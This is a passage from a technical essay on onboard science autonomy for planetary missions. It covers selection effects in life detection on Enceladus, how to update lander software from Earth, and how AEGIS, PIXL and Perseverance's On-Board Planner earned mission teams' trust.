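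Scientists would also need to know the false-positive rate in local water. Laboratory tests can estimate it, but grains on Enceladus might move differently. A lander could repeat Viking's control by heating part of a sample enough to kill any organisms, then filming it. If the number of apparent swimmers stayed the same, they would probably be grains. OWLS heats only the portion for its chemical instruments, so a mission would have to add this step for the microscopes.

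Selection can also make separate instruments seem to agree. Suppose the microscopes and the chemical instruments each give false positives for 10% of 200 lifeless samples, and their errors are independent. About two samples will be positive on both by chance. If a ranking rule favours samples with matching signs of life, as SYNOPSIS allows, the lander will send the data for those two first. The agreement would look like strong evidence of life to anyone who didn't know the lander had tested 198 other samples.

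Counts from the tracker can't include particles that it missed. Reserving part of each contact for randomly chosen data would help here too, because scientists could compare it with the data selected as lifelike.

### Who draws the conclusion

Wronkiewicz and colleagues would leave every scientific conclusion to people, while Ono and colleagues want spacecraft to form and test hypotheses on board because, they argue, some missions will have no time to consult Earth. A spacecraft passing Neptune's moon Triton might have to confirm a short-lived plume and change course to fly through it. A probe in another planetary system would have to survey its surroundings and choose its own measurements.

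Ono and colleagues suggest developing "AI scientists" before launch and involving broad science teams in the training so that the teams come to trust the results. The software would decide which further data to collect and return to support an extraordinary claim. The researchers compare its development to that of a PhD student who depends on advisers at first but eventually becomes an independent researcher.

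Much of this could work within Wronkiewicz and colleagues' rule, because software can test a hypothesis without reporting that it is true. After finding an apparent swimmer, for example, a lander could predict that heating the water would stop it, run the test and send both recordings to Earth. Scientists would still decide what the result meant, with better evidence than a single video.

Testing many hypotheses on board would create another selection effect. If the software tried 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing its test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Scientists who received only the successful test would greatly overestimate its importance. The software should therefore record each prediction before making the measurement and report every failed test.

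The disagreement is over Ono and colleagues' long-term goal of software that can verify its own claims without relying heavily on people. They also say nobody should require an AI agent to assert anything it cannot independently verify. Software could verify a calculation or a repeated measurement, but a claim of life would be much harder because the software would have to rule out non-living explanations, which may require new laboratory experiments. A large team with years of experience in Mars research and full access to the rover's data could not rule out such explanations at Cheyava Falls. By Ono and colleagues' standard, a lander with similar evidence could report its measurements and the tests it had run, but could not claim to have found life.

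## Changing the system's behaviour from Earth

When a lander's evidence is too weak to support a claim, scientists will want it to look for something more specific, and they will have to change its settings, models or code by radio. They may also need to make such changes because the target is unlike anything they planned for, or because an instrument has aged and a threshold chosen before launch no longer suits its images.

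After launch, the team behind NASA's Cassini spacecraft could change its route from Earth, but not what its instruments could measure. The team discovered the plume of Enceladus and sent Cassini through it several times, but, as Ono and colleagues note, engineers had designed the spacecraft's mass spectrometer and dust analyser only for small molecules.

Other surprises are easier to deal with. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was so rocky that the planned laser-based navigation seemed too risky for touchdown. The team switched to an experimental method of navigating by images.

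OWLS has a formal requirement that configuration files control the software's behaviour, that the team can update these files during a mission, and that the software sends enough information to show when an update is needed. Wronkiewicz and colleagues count this requirement as met at Mono Lake because operators could have edited a plain-text file, although nobody needed to. The field test therefore showed that the feature existed but did not test whether people could use it to fix a problem.

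### Five kinds of change

The table lists the changes roughly from least to most risky. The file sizes and the uplink rate of 1 kbit/s are illustrative.

| Change | What Earth sends | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and ranking weights | An edited text file | 2 kB | 16 seconds |
| Definition of utility | A new formula or set of rules | 5 kB | 40 seconds |
| Retrained model | Parameters for a forest of 100 trees | 100 kB | 13 minutes |
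| New code | A replacement program | 5 MB | 11 hours |
| Learning on board | Permission to learn, with limits | 1 kB | 8 seconds |

Upload size is a poor guide to risk, since the riskiest change needs the smallest file.

Ranking weights are the safest to change because they affect only the order of transmission. If the new order is worse, operators can restore the old one at the next contact, as long as the data are still in storage. The team can also test a new weight on Earth by rerunning the ranking on values it has already received. The most likely problem is a typing error. With a probability threshold of 5 instead of 0.5, for example, no particle could count as a swimmer, so the software should reject any value outside an allowed range.

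Detection thresholds need more testing because they change what the software extracts. HELM's tracker averaged 8.45 false points per frame in laboratory videos, against a required limit of 10. If a lower threshold revealed fainter cells but also produced 20% more false points, the average would rise to 10.14 and exceed that limit. Doubling the number of tracks would also increase HELM's larger bundle from 1.43 to about 2.51 megabytes, so a five-hour contact could carry only 30 bundles instead of 53.

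Scientists can also redefine what counts as valuable. HELM and FAME accept new definitions of all three ranking values, and SYNOPSIS, JPL's newer ranking program, reads its rules from a file. Wronkiewicz and colleagues demonstrated SYNOPSIS on data from 11 sites where the Curiosity rover had fired a laser at rocks to measure their composition. They scored each measurement by its manganese content, because manganese can be a sign of past water. Four of the five top-ranked measurements had the maximum score of 1, so the scores did not distinguish which of those four had the most manganese. A team that wanted to know would have to change the scale.

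The researchers also wrote a rule for the photographs that accompany the laser measurements. Each photograph normally scored 0.1, but the rule tripled this to 0.3 if a measurement of the same target scored at least 0.75. This moved photographs of manganese-rich rocks up the queue. The cutoff is abrupt, so a measurement that scores 0.74 leaves its photographs at 0.1. Before uploading a rule like this, a team should run it on past data and ask scientists whether they agree with the resulting order. A badly chosen rule produces no error message, because the software is working correctly even though it sends the wrong data.

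A new definition can use only properties that the software already measures. HELM has no feature for a particle's shape, so a score that favoured oddly shaped particles would need new code.

Wronkiewicz and colleagues expect a mission to train HELM's classifier on Earth and send new parameters when necessary. Engineers would have to test the new model on both old and new examples and compare its individual decisions with the old model's. If the old model found 166 of the 213 labelled swimmers and the new one found 170, the net gain of four could consist of 12 new successes and eight new failures. Engineers would also have to recalculate the correction that turns the model's scores into calibrated probabilities, because the existing correction was calculated for the old model.

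Most of the training examples that reach Earth would be ones the old model ranked highly. A new model trained mainly on those examples could miss the same things the old one missed, so engineers should also include tracks from videos that the lander chose at random.

New code can fail in ways that a new threshold usually can't. It might use too much memory, run too slowly or interfere with other programs, so engineers need to test it on a copy of the flight computer. SYNOPSIS reduces some of these risks. It uses only the memory blocks the flight software gives it at the start, and its developers have tested it by sending commands from a simulated ground station to simulated spacecraft software. They had not yet tested it on processors like those used in flight. They also report that ranking becomes slow with more than about 100 data products.

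A model that learns on board changes its parameters as new observations arrive. Engineers would have to test the learning process, not just one finished model, and they could not try every sequence of observations the lander might encounter. With nobody on board to label the tracks, the software might treat its own confident predictions as correct and assign even higher confidence to its mistakes. A week of vibration, for example, could lead it to classify jerky movement as normal for a drifting grain.

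DEMUD, the novelty detector, adapts in a milder way that is easier to follow. It adds each observation it selects to its model of what is familiar. If the lander sends those observations to Earth in full, the ground team can repeat the updates in the same order and reconstruct the model.

### Analysing stored recordings again

A new configuration can also improve the results from old observations if the lander has kept the recordings. Wronkiewicz and colleagues describe how a Mars mission might start by sending several detailed crops of each swimmer, then switch to smaller summaries if swimmers were common, to survey more of the site. Later it could return to a few of the best recordings and send much more detail from them.

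The storage and time needed for a change depend on how early in the analysis it comes. The table estimates both for 100 videos, using HELM's average file sizes and its average running times on the OWLS field computer.

| What has changed | What the lander must have kept | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Track coordinates | 12 MB | 50 seconds |
| Detection threshold | Raw videos | 126 GB | 3.5 hours |
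| Detection threshold, starting from saved intermediate files | Raw videos and intermediate files | 626 GB | 36 minutes |

A new classifier can score the old tracks without the videos, but the lander would need the videos to make new crops. A new detection threshold requires the raw videos because it may reveal particles that have no coordinates yet.

Saving the intermediate files is probably a poor use of storage, because the extra 500 gigabytes could instead hold nearly 400 more raw recordings. Saving them makes more sense on a slow processor. If HELM ran 50 times slower than on the field computer, analysing 100 videos would take about a week from the beginning, but 30 hours from the intermediate files.

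The ranking software could also give reanalysed data a low score. JEWEL lowers an observation's score if it resembles one the lander has already sent, and a new summary of an old video may closely resemble the old summary. With the diversity setting at its maximum, the improved summary could score almost 0. Operators would have to move it to a higher priority bin or tell JEWEL to ignore the old one.

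### Choosing settings with DECISION

Operators traditionally send a spacecraft a list of commands. With onboard science autonomy, they set goals instead, so they need to predict what the software will do with observations that nobody has seen. Castano, Dadaian and colleagues (2022) examined how operations would have to change and based their case study on a model shared by the people on the ground and the algorithms on board.

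Wronkiewicz and colleagues report that reconfiguring AEGIS, the rock-targeting program on two Mars rovers, is rare and takes the original researchers a lot of manual work. They want a reconfiguration process that takes hours or days, records what the scientists intended and produces results that others can reproduce.

JPL has been developing a ground tool for adjusting onboard programs, called Data-driven Efficient Configuration of Instruments by Scientific Intent for Operational Needs (DECISION). Lightholder, Mandrake and colleagues (2023) presented it in a poster, and Lightholder, Wronkiewicz and colleagues (2024) described the same workflow. Users choose a program and select labelled data similar to what they expect it to encounter. They then set a range for each parameter and choose how to judge the results, for example by accuracy, running time or memory use. The tool searches for good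 combinations and plots its progress so that users can see when further searching no longer helps. It also records how they reached their choice.

Ten settings with five possible values each give about 9.8 million configurations, and running HELM on the 41 laboratory videos with all of them would take the field computer about 1,600 years. DECISION instead uses a genetic algorithm, which tests a group of configurations, combines and slightly alters the best ones, and repeats the process. DECISION can also run on a supercomputer.

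A search like this can select a configuration that was merely lucky. Suppose 100 configurations each have a 70% chance of detecting any given swimmer, and the team tests them on 20 labelled swimmers. Each configuration has about a 4% chance of finding 18 or more. But if their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 100 did so, and it would appear to detect at least 90% of swimmers. The team can guard against this by testing the selected configuration on labelled data that the search never used.

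Finding suitable data will be harder just after a surprise, when the team most needs a new configuration. Simulated videos can help with a known problem such as crowding, but a simulation of an unfamiliar organism would depend on guesses about how it moves.

Neither poster includes performance results, so it is unclear whether scientists using DECISION can find better settings than the software's developers would choose by hand. Wronkiewicz and colleagues expected the team to complete the tool in 2024. An online index last checked the tool's public code repository, NASA-AMMOS's *DECISION* (2022), in June 2025 and listed no changes after 9 October 2024.

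### From a request to a working update

In one laboratory video, HELM gave swimmers moving in slow curves probabilities of only 40% to 60%. If this happened on Enceladus, a careful correction might go as follows.

1. A scientist notices curved streaks in several motion history images and finds that HELM gave those tracks low probabilities. The request lists the videos and says what the change should achieve.
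2. Engineers run the same tracks through their copy of the classifier. If they get the same low probabilities, the lander's copy is probably not corrupted and the model itself needs work.
3. They look for the mildest remedy. Moving the videos up the queue by hand would help with these examples, but recognising future ones would probably require a retrained classifier.
4. They label the new tracks, retrain the model and test it on tracks kept out of the training. They also list every earlier decision that would change.
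5. A reviewer from outside the development team checks the results, and the team gives the approved files a version number.
6. The team uploads the files to spare storage while the old model stays in use. The lander calculates a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, and sends it back. A mismatch would mean that the file had changed on the way.
7. The lander runs the new model on a stored video for which the team has already calculated the correct output on Earth.
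8. If the outputs match, the team tells the lander to switch models at a set time. The old model stays on board in case the team needs to restore it.

If the upload, the trial and the switch each used a separate contact, the new model would start running 66 hours after the upload began. Even a well-prepared change could take days on Enceladus, although JPL says that OWLS lets scientists tune the processing "on the fly". Labelling and testing would probably take longer.

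The team then needs a record of which version made each decision, in case it has to investigate one later. SYNOPSIS already saves its ranked list as a text file, with the location and scores of every data product. Each entry should also identify the versions of the program, settings, model and probability correction. At four bytes each, these labels would add only 16 bytes per video.

Without the labels, a change in the software could look like a change on the moon. Suppose the old classifier wrongly marks one drifting grain in a thousand as a swimmer, and the new one marks two. In 15,000 tracks from lifeless water, the number of apparent swimmers would rise from about 15 to about 30. Scientists who didn't know about the update might think something had started to grow. The team could check by running the new classifier on the earlier tracks.

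### How much a distant spacecraft should change

Ono and colleagues argue for wide adaptability because NASA's step-by-step approach to exploring Mars, which has taken 22 missions over several decades, would take centuries in the outer solar system. A mission that finds something unexpected there can't count on a successor, so it would have to adapt to the finding and investigate it further itself.

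Ono and colleagues propose "software-defined" spacecraft, whose hardware can do different jobs when its software changes. For example, a phased-array antenna can redirect its beam or form several at once, whereas a dish antenna's shape fixes its beam. Europa Clipper's mass spectrometer can already adjust the range of masses it measures and how finely it separates them. Cassini would have benefited from such an instrument if its range had included larger molecules. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that drilling and movement are harder to redefine in software. NASA's InSight lander could not get its heat probe to the planned depth on Mars, probably because the soil was less cohesive than expected.

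The argument for keeping HELM's behaviour fixed is that engineers know its error rates only for the versions they have tested, and any claim of life would depend on those rates. Even a careful update process will sometimes let a fault through. If each update had a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, 20 updates would have about a 33% chance of introducing at least one.

Changes to later stages of the analysis preserve more of the earlier test evidence. New ranking weights leave the tests of the tracker and classifier valid. A new classifier leaves the tracker's results valid, but a new tracker changes the classifier's input, so engineers would have to retest both the tracker and the classifier. HELM's separate modules make it easier to limit retesting, which is a good reason to prefer changing a later stage when that would solve the problem.

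Software can also respond to its surroundings without changing its rules. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025) propose a system that chooses which instrument to use next based on the measurements so far, allowing for uncertainty about what those measurements mean. They calculate in advance a policy that links each situation to an action, so engineers could test it before the spacecraft used it.

The surprises that Ono and colleagues describe support changing the system from Earth more strongly than they support letting it learn on board. At Bennu, people had time to study the problem and choose another navigation method. An Enceladus lander with a two-year surface mission could also wait several days for a tested update. A spacecraft flying past Neptune's moon Triton might not have that time, so the argument for letting it adapt on its own is much stronger.

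Onboard learning would also make explanations calculated on Earth less reliable, because the ground team's copy of the model would soon be out of date. For a small model, the lander could send the new parameters after every update. A 100-kilobyte forest would take about 24 seconds to send at 34 kbit/s, while a neural network with a million four-byte weights would take about 16 minutes. The team could then reproduce the model's decisions but would still have to test each version to learn its error rates.

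A safer arrangement would let the lander train a new model but not use it until people had approved it. The lander could also keep running the original classifier alongside any replacement, which would take the field computer only about 0.2 seconds per video. If only the new model reported more swimmers, scientists would know to investigate the update before looking for a cause in the water.

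## What systems in flight show about trust

Software on several spacecraft already makes science decisions without waiting for approval from Earth, and mission teams have come to rely on some of it. The example closest to the OWLS programs is AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), which JPL developed to pick targets for Mars rovers. It searches an image for possible targets, ranks them by the scientists' criteria and acts on the result.

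### How AEGIS chooses a rock

The Curiosity rover's ChemCam instrument vaporises a speck of rock with a laser from up to about seven metres away, then identifies the chemical elements from the light of the flash. Each spot is less than a millimetre wide, so operators normally use images to choose a target. After a drive, they must wait for the rover to send images of its new surroundings, and the rover may then have to wait until the next day for instructions. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes how the AEGIS software lets the rover find a target and measure it straight away.

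1. The rover photographs its surroundings with a navigation camera.
2. AEGIS looks for edges, where the brightness changes sharply, and joins them into closed outlines. Each outline is a possible target.
3. It measures properties of each target, such as size, shape and brightness.
4. It rejects any target that breaks the scientists' limits, for example by being too small or too far away.
5. It ranks the rest by how well they match the properties the scientists asked for.
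6. It points ChemCam at the best target and takes the measurement.

As a simplified example, suppose scientists want large, pale rocks at least 5 cm wide and within 7 metres. Each rock's score gives equal weight to its brightness, on a scale of 0 to 1, and its width as a fraction of 20 cm. The rocks and scoring rule are invented.

| Target | Width | Brightness | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
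| A | 2 cm | 0.9 | 3 m | Rejected as too small |
| B | 12 cm | 0.4 | 4 m | 0.50 |
| C | 8 cm | 0.8 | 3 m | 0.60 |
| D | 20 cm | 0.7 | 9 m | Rejected as too far away |

The rover would fire at C. If width carried 80% of the weight, B would score 0.56 and C 0.48, so the rover would fire at B. A scientist who disliked the choice could trace it to a particular limit or weight.

The measured properties are only a rough guide to a rock's composition, which is unknown until the laser fires. Pale dust can make a dark rock look pale, and a shadow can have a closed outline like a rock's.

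Francis, Estlin and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that AEGIS can also correct the aim when scientists have chosen the target. A pointing error of a thousandth of a radian (about 0.06 degrees) moves the laser spot by 3 mm at a distance of 3 metres, enough to miss a mineral vein 2 mm wide. Scientists give up very little control, because the software only helps the laser hit the target they chose.

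### How well AEGIS works

JPL uploaded AEGIS to the Opportunity rover in 2010 to choose targets for its panoramic camera, according to Estlin, Nelson and Wiens (2015). Curiosity's team began using it routinely in May 2016. The rover used it 54 times in the first 11 months, or about once every six days, according to Space.com's *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*.

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 km of driving through new terrain, the software picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% or so without intelligent targeting. If all 54 uses counted, 51 hits would give a rate of 94%, compared with about 13 hits for untargeted shots. With so few uses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 98%, but even 85% is far better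 than 24%.

The result measures how often AEGIS found the kind of material the scientists had specified, not whether that material was the most valuable thing in view. A strange rock that fell outside one of the limits would count as a correct rejection.

The team also reports that AEGIS greatly reduced lost time, that ChemCam collected data much faster, and that scientists quickly adopted the software and changed their exploration strategy because of it. *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations*, by Francis, Estlin and colleagues, describes how the mission adapted its science planning to include autonomously selected targets.

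Scientists had good reasons to accept AEGIS. Without it, the rover would often have taken an untargeted shot or made no measurement until the next day. A bad choice wasted one measurement, and the team could still pick its own targets later if the rover had not moved on. Mistakes were also easy to see. Published examples show the rover's image with rejected targets outlined in one colour, accepted ones in another and the top two shaded, so a scientist can spot a better rock that AEGIS passed over. No one could check HELM's rejections this way without requesting the video.

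Perseverance now also uses AEGIS with its SuperCam laser instrument. Reconfiguring AEGIS is still rare and laborious. That may be tolerable for a rover whose scientists often want the same kinds of rock, but it would be a serious weakness on a lander that might have to change its target within days.

### Dust devils, volcanoes and X-ray scans

Onboard science on Mars began before AEGIS. In 2006, JPL uploaded software to the Spirit and Opportunity rovers that looked for dust devils and clouds, which Rebecca Castano of JPL and colleagues described in 2008. The software looked for dust devils by comparing successive images taken from the same position to find regions that had changed. It looked for clouds by separating the sky from the ground and checking for variations in the sky's brightness. The rovers could then give priority to images that contained dust devils or clouds. Previously, many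 of the images they sent had shown empty landscape or clear sky.

This is a small version of the job HELM would do, because software influenced which images reached Earth. But dust devils are common in the Martian summer, so scientists lost little when the software missed one. They also already knew what dust devils looked like and could judge each detection by eye.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite searched images for volcanic eruptions, floods and changes in ice, and its planner could schedule follow-up observations without human approval. In 2004, for example, it detected volcanic activity at Mount Erebus in Antarctica and arranged another observation. The planner was in operational use for more than 12 years, up to 2017 (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). This is the longest record of any system described here, but the satellite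 was in Earth orbit, where operators could get data back quickly and check an eruption against other satellites or reports from the ground.

Perseverance's X-ray instrument, PIXL, makes a more limited decision. It scans rock point by point and can take a longer reading wherever the first one meets a criterion set by scientists, such as a composition that suggests a phosphate mineral. Peter Lawson and colleagues described this adaptive sampling in 2025.

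This can save a lot of time. Suppose a scan measures 2,000 points for 10 seconds each, which takes about 5.6 hours. Measuring a point for four times as long roughly halves the random noise relative to the signal. Measuring every point that long would add nearly 17 hours, but measuring only the 50 most interesting points that long would add 25 minutes. A badly written rule would waste those 25 minutes or leave an interesting point with a noisy reading, but scientists would still have the 10-second reading from every point. The same reasoning supports sending a basic summary of every microscope video.

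### A planner that controls the rover's day

Perseverance's On-Board Planner has more authority over a Mars rover's daily work than any other software. People choose the activities, and the planner schedules them, along with the rover's sleep and the heating of its motors and instruments.

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance started each activity at a time that people had set in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Operators had to allow extra time in case something ran late. Most activities finished early, so the rover sat idle while using energy to stay awake. On Curiosity, which used the same approach, activities took an average of 28% less time than planned.

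The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals. For smaller changes, a simpler program checks once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait.

*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes the planner as a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It places activities in order of priority and never moves one to make room for another. Suppose activities A and B each take an hour. A can run at any time from 10:00 to 12:00, but B has to start at 10:00. If A has the higher priority and the planner puts it at 10:00, B can't run. A planner that could move activities would shift A to 11:00 and fit in both. With the simpler planner, operators can see why B was left out and fix the problem by giving B the higher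 priority.

The rover's slow processor was one reason for this choice. The planner shares a RAD750 with other critical software, and the engineers aimed to keep each round of scheduling under 30 seconds. They also gave up some performance to make the planner easier to test. For example, they developed a more accurate way for the planner to account for its own running time, but decided the gain was not worth the extra complexity. They also replaced one calculation with a lookup table, which helped them prove that the planner would always finish.

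### What the planner has achieved

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner increased the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Earlier figures suggest that part of the gain comes from activities that scientists mark as optional, which the rover does only if it has the time and energy. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols (Martian days) in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of other activities.

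A count of activities is an imperfect measure of science, because a short weather observation counts as much as a long scan of a rock. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover finishes the day with more energy in its battery, so it needs fewer days to recharge and reaches its next science site sooner. Because the battery's capacity is limited, however, the rover may waste some of the energy it saves if there are no optional activities to use it.

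Any comparison with the earlier method also has to allow for changes in terrain, season and the rover's power supply, which weakens with age. Simulating the old fixed schedule for the same days and activities would give the best comparison.

The planner was in control when Perseverance collected its core sample from Cheyava Falls, and on several of the days when the rover gathered the supporting data. People chose the rock and interpreted the results. By December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over 700 sols and was revising its schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026).

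### Introducing the planner in stages

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a "crawl, walk, run" approach in which the team gave the planner more authority at each stage.

| Date | Stage | What the planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Tests on a full-scale test rover | Run realistic plans on Earth |
| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Mars | Control dummy activities for about 30 minutes, then communications, sleep and heating, then a whole sol of real activities |
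| August 2023 | Full rehearsal with the operations teams | Run two days of plans on the test rover |
| October 2023 | Regular use | Start activities early or late, but not change their order |
| Later | Extended use | Reorder activities within limits, lengthen drives and add optional activities |

Before the trials, the engineers had completed many of their 182 test cases. They also had plans from about 500 sols of the rover's earlier work, which they converted for the new planner. This record let them drop a formal campaign of randomised simulations that would have been critical if the planner had controlled the rover from landing. A lander on Enceladus would have no earlier plans from the site, so its engineers would have to rely on simulations.

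Operators needed training as well as tests. More than 150 people took part in seven training sessions with over ten hours of material. For about the first six months, each planning team included a specialist who understood how the planner behaved. The planner's developers also met the instrument teams every week from February to May 2023 to check that the new method would still produce the observations those teams wanted.

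The planner's developers told scientists that it could adjust the timing of an activity, but that scientists would still control the activity's content and when the rover was allowed to do it. This promise probably made the planner much easier to accept. The developers of a ranking program like JEWEL could not make the same promise, because its purpose is to decide the order in which scientists see the data.

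Experience also helped build trust. The rover once filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, and a scientist responded that "'optional' is our friend". But even with this trust, the team left several of the planner's functions switched off, including one that took account of data volume, because their benefits did not justify the effort of testing and supporting them.

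By early 2025, the mission had filed 159 incident reports, 25 of them connected with the new system. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes more than half of the six to the heating rules, which depended on new scripts and on manual checks on Earth. The mission returned to its old method only when the Sun blocked communications and during a software update, not because of any incident.

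The rollout was careful but slow. One of the original goals was to begin using the planner within 90 days of landing, but regular use started after more than two and a half years. The proposed Europa Lander would have been inoperable for most of that time.

### Finding out why the software acted

Operators need a record of what Perseverance's planner did so they can check its decisions. The planner considers many possible schedules during each revision, and sending all of them would take too much data. The rover instead sends a summary of each complete schedule, along with the conditions at the start and end.

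Engineers can then run the same scheduling code on Earth from the conditions recorded on Mars. This reproduces every step of the decision and reconstructs the planner's estimates of energy and other resources. It is the best evidence from flight that explanations can be recomputed on Earth, as suggested for HELM's classifier, although the planner's inputs are much smaller than a microscope video.

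*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) addresses harder cases through eight scenarios for an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. In one, the spacecraft detects a plume while mapping Triton, interrupts the map to photograph the plume, and then replans the rest. In another, a camera resets partway through and the software fits the remaining observations into the time left.

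Both scenarios could leave a gap in the map, and operators would have to find out whether a deliberate choice or a fault caused it. With a traditional spacecraft, they compare the data they receive with a single prediction, but autonomous software can produce many acceptable outcomes, and a fault may look like one of them.

Castano and colleagues propose tools to help operators before and after the software acts. Scientists first enter their goals and priorities, and how much factors such as the number of plumes or the length of an activity are likely to vary. The tools simulate many possible outcomes, and the team adjusts the goals until it is satisfied with the range of results. After the spacecraft sends back its data, one display compares what happened with the simulated range. Another relates each decision to the team's goals, the condition of the spacecraft and what its software had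 detected around it.

The spacecraft may not be able to send every image that influenced a decision, so the tools would use models to fill in the gaps. This makes the explanations less reliable than Perseverance's replays. If the software mistook a camera fault for a plume, a model that assumed the camera was working properly could produce a convincing but false explanation. Operators would need the display to separate what the spacecraft recorded from what the tools inferred.

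JPL operators and scientists tried mock-ups of the displays in an initial study, and Castano and colleagues concluded that the tools were suitable for running autonomous missions. Mock-ups can show whether people understand a display and find it useful, but not whether its explanations would be correct on a real mission or whether operators would notice a hidden fault under time pressure. Perseverance's replay tool has since performed some of the displays' functions in flight, but only for scheduling decisions.

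### Why these systems were easier to accept

The missions gave each program a limited decision to make, and most mistakes would have been cheap.

| System | What it decides | Usual cost of a bad decision | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Which rock to measure next | One wasted measurement | Look at the other rocks in the image |
| Dust-devil and cloud detector | Which images to favour | A missed example of a common event | Look at the images the rover sends |
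| Earth Observing-1 | Whether to observe a place again | A missed or unnecessary observation | Compare with other satellites or ground reports |
| PIXL adaptive sampling | Where to take longer readings | Some lost time or a noisier reading | Compare the short readings from all points |
| On-Board Planner | When to do approved activities | A delayed or missed activity | Compare the schedule with the request and replay the decision |

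The planner needed far more testing than its usual mistakes would justify, because mismanaging heat or power could damage the rover. But most of the planner's failures are obvious to the ground team, which knows what it asked for and can see what is missing. If HELM missed a cell, the team would not see that anything was missing.

These missions also had less to lose by the time they adopted the software. Spirit, Opportunity, Curiosity and Earth Observing-1 had completed their primary missions before they began using these programs, and so had Perseverance when the planner took over. A serious failure would still have been a major loss, but each mission had already returned most of the data its designers had promised. A lander with only a short time to look for life would need to use such software from the start.

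The rovers' teams also had time to learn. Curiosity's scientists saw a new AEGIS result about once every six days and had years to get used to its choices. At that pace, the team on a 30-day Europa Lander mission would see only five results, too few to learn much about how often the software made mistakes. Scientists would therefore have to gain most of their experience with the software before launch, by using it on laboratory samples and at places like Mono Lake.

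How readily people accept autonomy also depends on the decision being automated. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover's self-driving system evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km it travelled in its first Mars year. Driving has a clear test of success, since the rover either reaches its destination safely or does not, whereas scientists may disagree for years about whether an observation was worth sending.

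Most accounts of these successes come from the people who built the systems. Raymond Francis led the deployment of AEGIS on Curiosity, and he and Daniel Gaines both worked on the planner. Their figures are detailed and useful, but an independent survey of the scientists would be better evidence of trust. The systems that reached flight are also a favourable sample, because programs that mission teams rejected have no flight record.

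No deep-space mission has yet relied on software as the main filter for data that scientists could not replace. One of Castano and colleagues' Neptune scenarios would come close. The spacecraft would monitor charged particles for signs that magnetic field lines had broken and reconnected, and keep the detailed data only if it found them. Data on any event the detector missed would be lost for good, and AEGIS's 93% success rate does not measure how often that would happen.

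A mission with a faster link could provide better evidence by running a ranking program without letting it withhold anything. The spacecraft would send its full data as usual, along with the program's ranking, and scientists could count the valuable observations the program would have held back. This would measure false negatives in flight, which these systems' published success rates do not. Such a trial on Mars could not, however, show how well HELM would recognise a swimming cell from Enceladus.
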